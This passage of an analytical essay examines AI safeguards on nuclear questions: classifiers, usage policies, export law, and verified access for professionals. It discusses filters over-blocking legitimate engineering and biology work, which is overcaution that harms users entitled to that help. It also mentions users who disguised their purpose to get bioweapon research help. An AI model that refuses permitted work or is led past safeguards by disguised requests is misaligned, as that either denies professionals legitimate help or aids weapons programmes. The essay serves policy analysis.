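Khlaaf's objection is strongest for warhead design, where the important facts are secret. It is weaker for producing material, because much of the useful knowledge about reprocessing is already public and a capable model may work out some of the rest.

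She is right, though, that a good filter score doesn't show that Claude would be dangerous without the filter. Anthropic announced how well the classifier sorts prompts, but not how much nuclear help Claude could give without it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it blocks useful assistance or mostly blocks information people could find elsewhere. Publishing even a brief conclusion from the NNSA's year of testing would help settle this.

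### What the developers' rules forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users from working on nuclear weapons, "including developing weapons-critical technology (such as fissile material production, enrichment, or device design)". The company added the reference to enrichment recently. The policy's wording from the spring of 2026, archived in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), covered nuclear weapons "or their precursors" but did not mention enrichment.

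OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive). Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) starts with a general ban on "dangerous or illegal activities".

An engineer at a commercial enrichment plant would have trouble applying Anthropic's rule. The ban appears under a heading about weapons, which suggests that it covers only enrichment for weapons. Anthropic also states that its prohibitions do not categorically exclude any industry. But the wording treats enrichment itself as "weapons-critical", and a cautious reader at a fuel company could reasonably conclude that the whole subject is prohibited. OpenAI's rule seems to allow the same engineer's work, because making reactor fuel is not weapons development.

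Neither rule matches the law. Part 810 restricts assistance with enrichment abroad whatever its purpose, so an answer could comply with OpenAI's ban on weapons work and still need the Secretary of Energy's authorization. Anthropic also tells users to obey the laws "in your jurisdiction", but a Chinese engineer who asks about a reactor component may not be breaking any Chinese law. The American company that answers needs the authorization, and it cannot transfer that duty to users through its terms of use.

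The classifier might apply a clearer line than the written rules, but neither the NNSA nor Anthropic has published the indicators. Reporters who covered the launch disagreed about how the tool handles reactor questions. Axios treated such questions as harmless, describing a tool that could tell a scientist asking about reactors from a spy looking for weapons secrets. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) gave conversations about building nuclear reactors as an example of what the tool could block. Enrichment and reprocessing are harder cases than reactors, and outsiders can't tell how the classifier sorts questions about them.

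Keeping the list private makes sense because publishing it would tell people what to avoid typing. But secrecy also prevents fuel engineers from knowing in advance whether their work is acceptable, and independent experts from pointing out badly chosen criteria. American exporters can at least ask the Energy Department in advance how Part 810 applies to them. OpenAI lets users appeal enforcement decisions, but this helps only after a wrong decision has been made.

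Developers could publish worked examples, as the Energy Department does for Part 810, instead of indicators. Engineers would learn a great deal from a few dozen examples drawn from ordinary nuclear work, which would be of very little use to a weapons programme.

### Three requests in four fields

Such examples would have to cover the four fields where civilian and weapons work overlap most. In each, a user might want to understand a principle, do a job at a licensed facility, or fix a production problem at an unnamed plant.

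| Field | Understand a principle | Do a licensed facility's job | Fix an unnamed plant's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotope separation | Why isotopes are hard to separate | Prepare an enrichment plant's material accounts for inspectors | Find out why enrichment output has fallen |
| Plutonium chemistry | Why chemistry can separate plutonium from uranium | Apply published rules on treating plutonium waste | Recover more plutonium from used fuel |
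| Criticality analysis | What makes a chain reaction grow or die out | Check that a storage limit has enough margin | Set limits for equipment that handles fissile material |
| Transport codes and data | How random sampling can simulate neutrons | Correct an input file for a power reactor's shielding | Model fissile material in an unexplained arrangement |

A model can safely explain the principles in all four fields because they are already public. Requests about real plants need more thought, and the sensible answer differs by field.

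A model can help least with enrichment. It can explain the published accounting rules to staff at a licensed plant, but Part 810 requires a specific authorization for help improving the plant's machines, even if the user really works for a respected European company. The element the user mentions matters more than the enrichment level. Hospitals need separated isotopes of many elements, and questions about them are usually innocent, although Raizen's work on medical isotopes also raised questions about uranium.

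For plutonium, the intended destination of the material can help sort requests. Cleaning up an old nuclear site involves fixing plutonium in stable waste, while recovering more of it involves extracting it from used fuel. The difference is usually clear from the request. The model should refuse to diagnose a fault at an unnamed reprocessing plant, because advice specific to that plant could help more than the published papers that worried GAO's auditors.

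Refusing a question about criticality can itself be dangerous, as the Tokaimura accident suggests, so a model should always explain the danger. It can also check a limit for a licensed site, as long as the site's qualified staff make the final decision. If someone asks for limits for an unnamed plant that handles enriched uranium, calculating them could help a secret producer work safely. The model can decline to calculate but still tell the user to stop work, keep people away, and call the site's criticality specialists or the regulator. This gives honest workers the advice they need most while giving a secret plant almost no help.

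When a request involves a transport code, a model can judge it by the input file, much as the IAEA judged Iran's calculations. An input file for a power reactor's shielding contains materials and shapes an engineer would expect. A file that describes fissile material but no recognisable reactor, store or shipping container needs an explanation before a model helps with it. The explanation may be benign, such as a student's exercise or a benchmark experiment, and published descriptions can confirm some of these.

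### What a model can check

A model with a search tool can often determine whether an answer is already public. Because regulators publish many of the licences they issue, it can also look up a facility and check whether the task fits its licence. If someone claims to work at a fuel fabrication plant but asks about recovering plutonium from used fuel, public information is enough to reveal the mismatch.

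The classifier cannot confirm from the conversation that the user works at the plant, or establish the user's nationality, which matters under Part 810. It also cannot track whether a calculation ends up in a safety report or a weapons office. Even RSICC, which vets everyone who applies for the MCNP transport code, depends on applicants to be honest about their purpose.

A user who supplies detailed plant data and uses the right vocabulary sounds like a professional, but engineers in a secret programme would be professionals too. The detail shows that the user probably has a real plant, but this doesn't mean inspectors know about it. A crude filter is more likely to flag a naive question about how bombs work than an expert's question about a plant, although the naive question is less likely to matter.

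Looking at more than one conversation can expose a disguised project, just as it helped with the news about the Middle East. In September 2026 Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reported that the users had hidden their location and purpose, and that individual requests could look legitimate. Anthropic acted on the pattern. A nuclear case would probably need the same approach, because a reviewer can learn almost nothing from a single question about a pump or a solvent.

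### Professionals whom the filters block

In *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, Anthropic acknowledges that its filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons may sometimes block normal content. They are meant to stop long pieces of work that could lead to a catastrophe, not general science, teaching or commonly available information. The company tells users that a blocked message does not by itself mean they broke the rules.

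The documented complaints come mainly from fields other than nuclear engineering. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* reports that, after the model's release, users said its filter had flagged ordinary software development, computational structural biology, and cybersecurity teaching material. There are far fewer nuclear engineers than programmers, so a lack of public complaints from them does not mean that the filters handle their questions correctly.

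Biology is the clearest example of how a developer makes this choice. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a deliberate safety margin, a band of very likely harmless questions that the filter blocks anyway. Anthropic preferred this to delaying the whole model by weeks or months. In August 2026, after rewriting the filter's rules and retraining it, the company reported about 85 percent fewer biology blocks.

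When a question to Fable 5 is blocked, the user still gets an answer from Opus 5, a model with less ability in biology. The same approach could work well for nuclear engineers. A weaker model could summarize a licensing rule almost as well, but it would lack the ability to solve difficult production problems that makes the stronger model a concern.

The Fable 5 episode also shows how much unnecessary blocking a developer may accept at launch. Anthropic defended the blocking by citing its own finding that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift in biology. No developer has published a comparable finding about nuclear weapons, and the Amazon trial found no material uplift for its inexperienced smugglers. A wide safety margin around all nuclear engineering would therefore be harder to justify. Few people outside the industry need detailed help with enrichment or reprocessing,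 so a narrow margin around those two topics is easier to defend.

### Verified access

Developers have begun to let some professionals past the filters after checking who they are. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program for security specialists and a Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* describes three levels of the security programme. Independent researchers can apply for the Defense Access level, and organisations on certain business plans can apply for all three.

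The biology programme is more selective. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes how the company developed the programme with the US government, so the dispute of early 2026 did not end all cooperation between them. Participants use Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but has filters designed for professional research. All other protections stay in place. Anthropic started with a small group of American organisations.

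OpenAI has a similar scheme for biologists at selected institutions. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard protections can cause "high friction for some researchers" with beneficial aims. OpenAI can also grant approved partners exceptions to its usage rules case by case.

Anthropic's usage policy names access programmes for security and biology but none for nuclear work. The Sonnet 4.5 filters cover nuclear subjects, and vetted researchers can ask Anthropic's support team for access that the filters would otherwise block, so a nuclear engineer may be able to get access this way. But a standing programme with published conditions would be easier to find and harder to apply arbitrarily.

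RSICC's licences tie each user to an employer and a stated purpose. An AI developer could follow this model by checking the same facts and comparing them with what the user later asks. If the work no longer matched the stated purpose, the developer could withdraw access at once.

Reactor companies that want to protect their trade secrets might use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system Anthropic has announced. The customer stores the data on its own cloud infrastructure and, by default, does any human review itself. Because the customer would be investigating its own staff, the developer would need to be confident about the customer before granting access. A company that holds a nuclear licence and that a regulator inspects is a better candidate than one whose only credential is a website.

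Verifying users creates a legal problem that is smaller for the biology programmes. A developer that answers anonymous strangers can deny a wilful violation of Part 810 by saying it did not know a user was foreign, but it can't say this once it has checked the user's passport. If it then gave a verified French engineer detailed help with enrichment, it would be exporting controlled technology to someone it knew was foreign. It would need the Secretary of Energy's authorization even if it knew the engineer was honest.

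A nuclear programme would therefore work best for reactor, shielding and criticality staff at American sites and in countries with general authorization, where the developer could report what it had shared. It would be less suitable for enrichment staff, even in the United States, because many details of American plants are Restricted Data, which nobody may type into a commercial chatbot. Companies that want AI help with those details would need models on their own secure computers.
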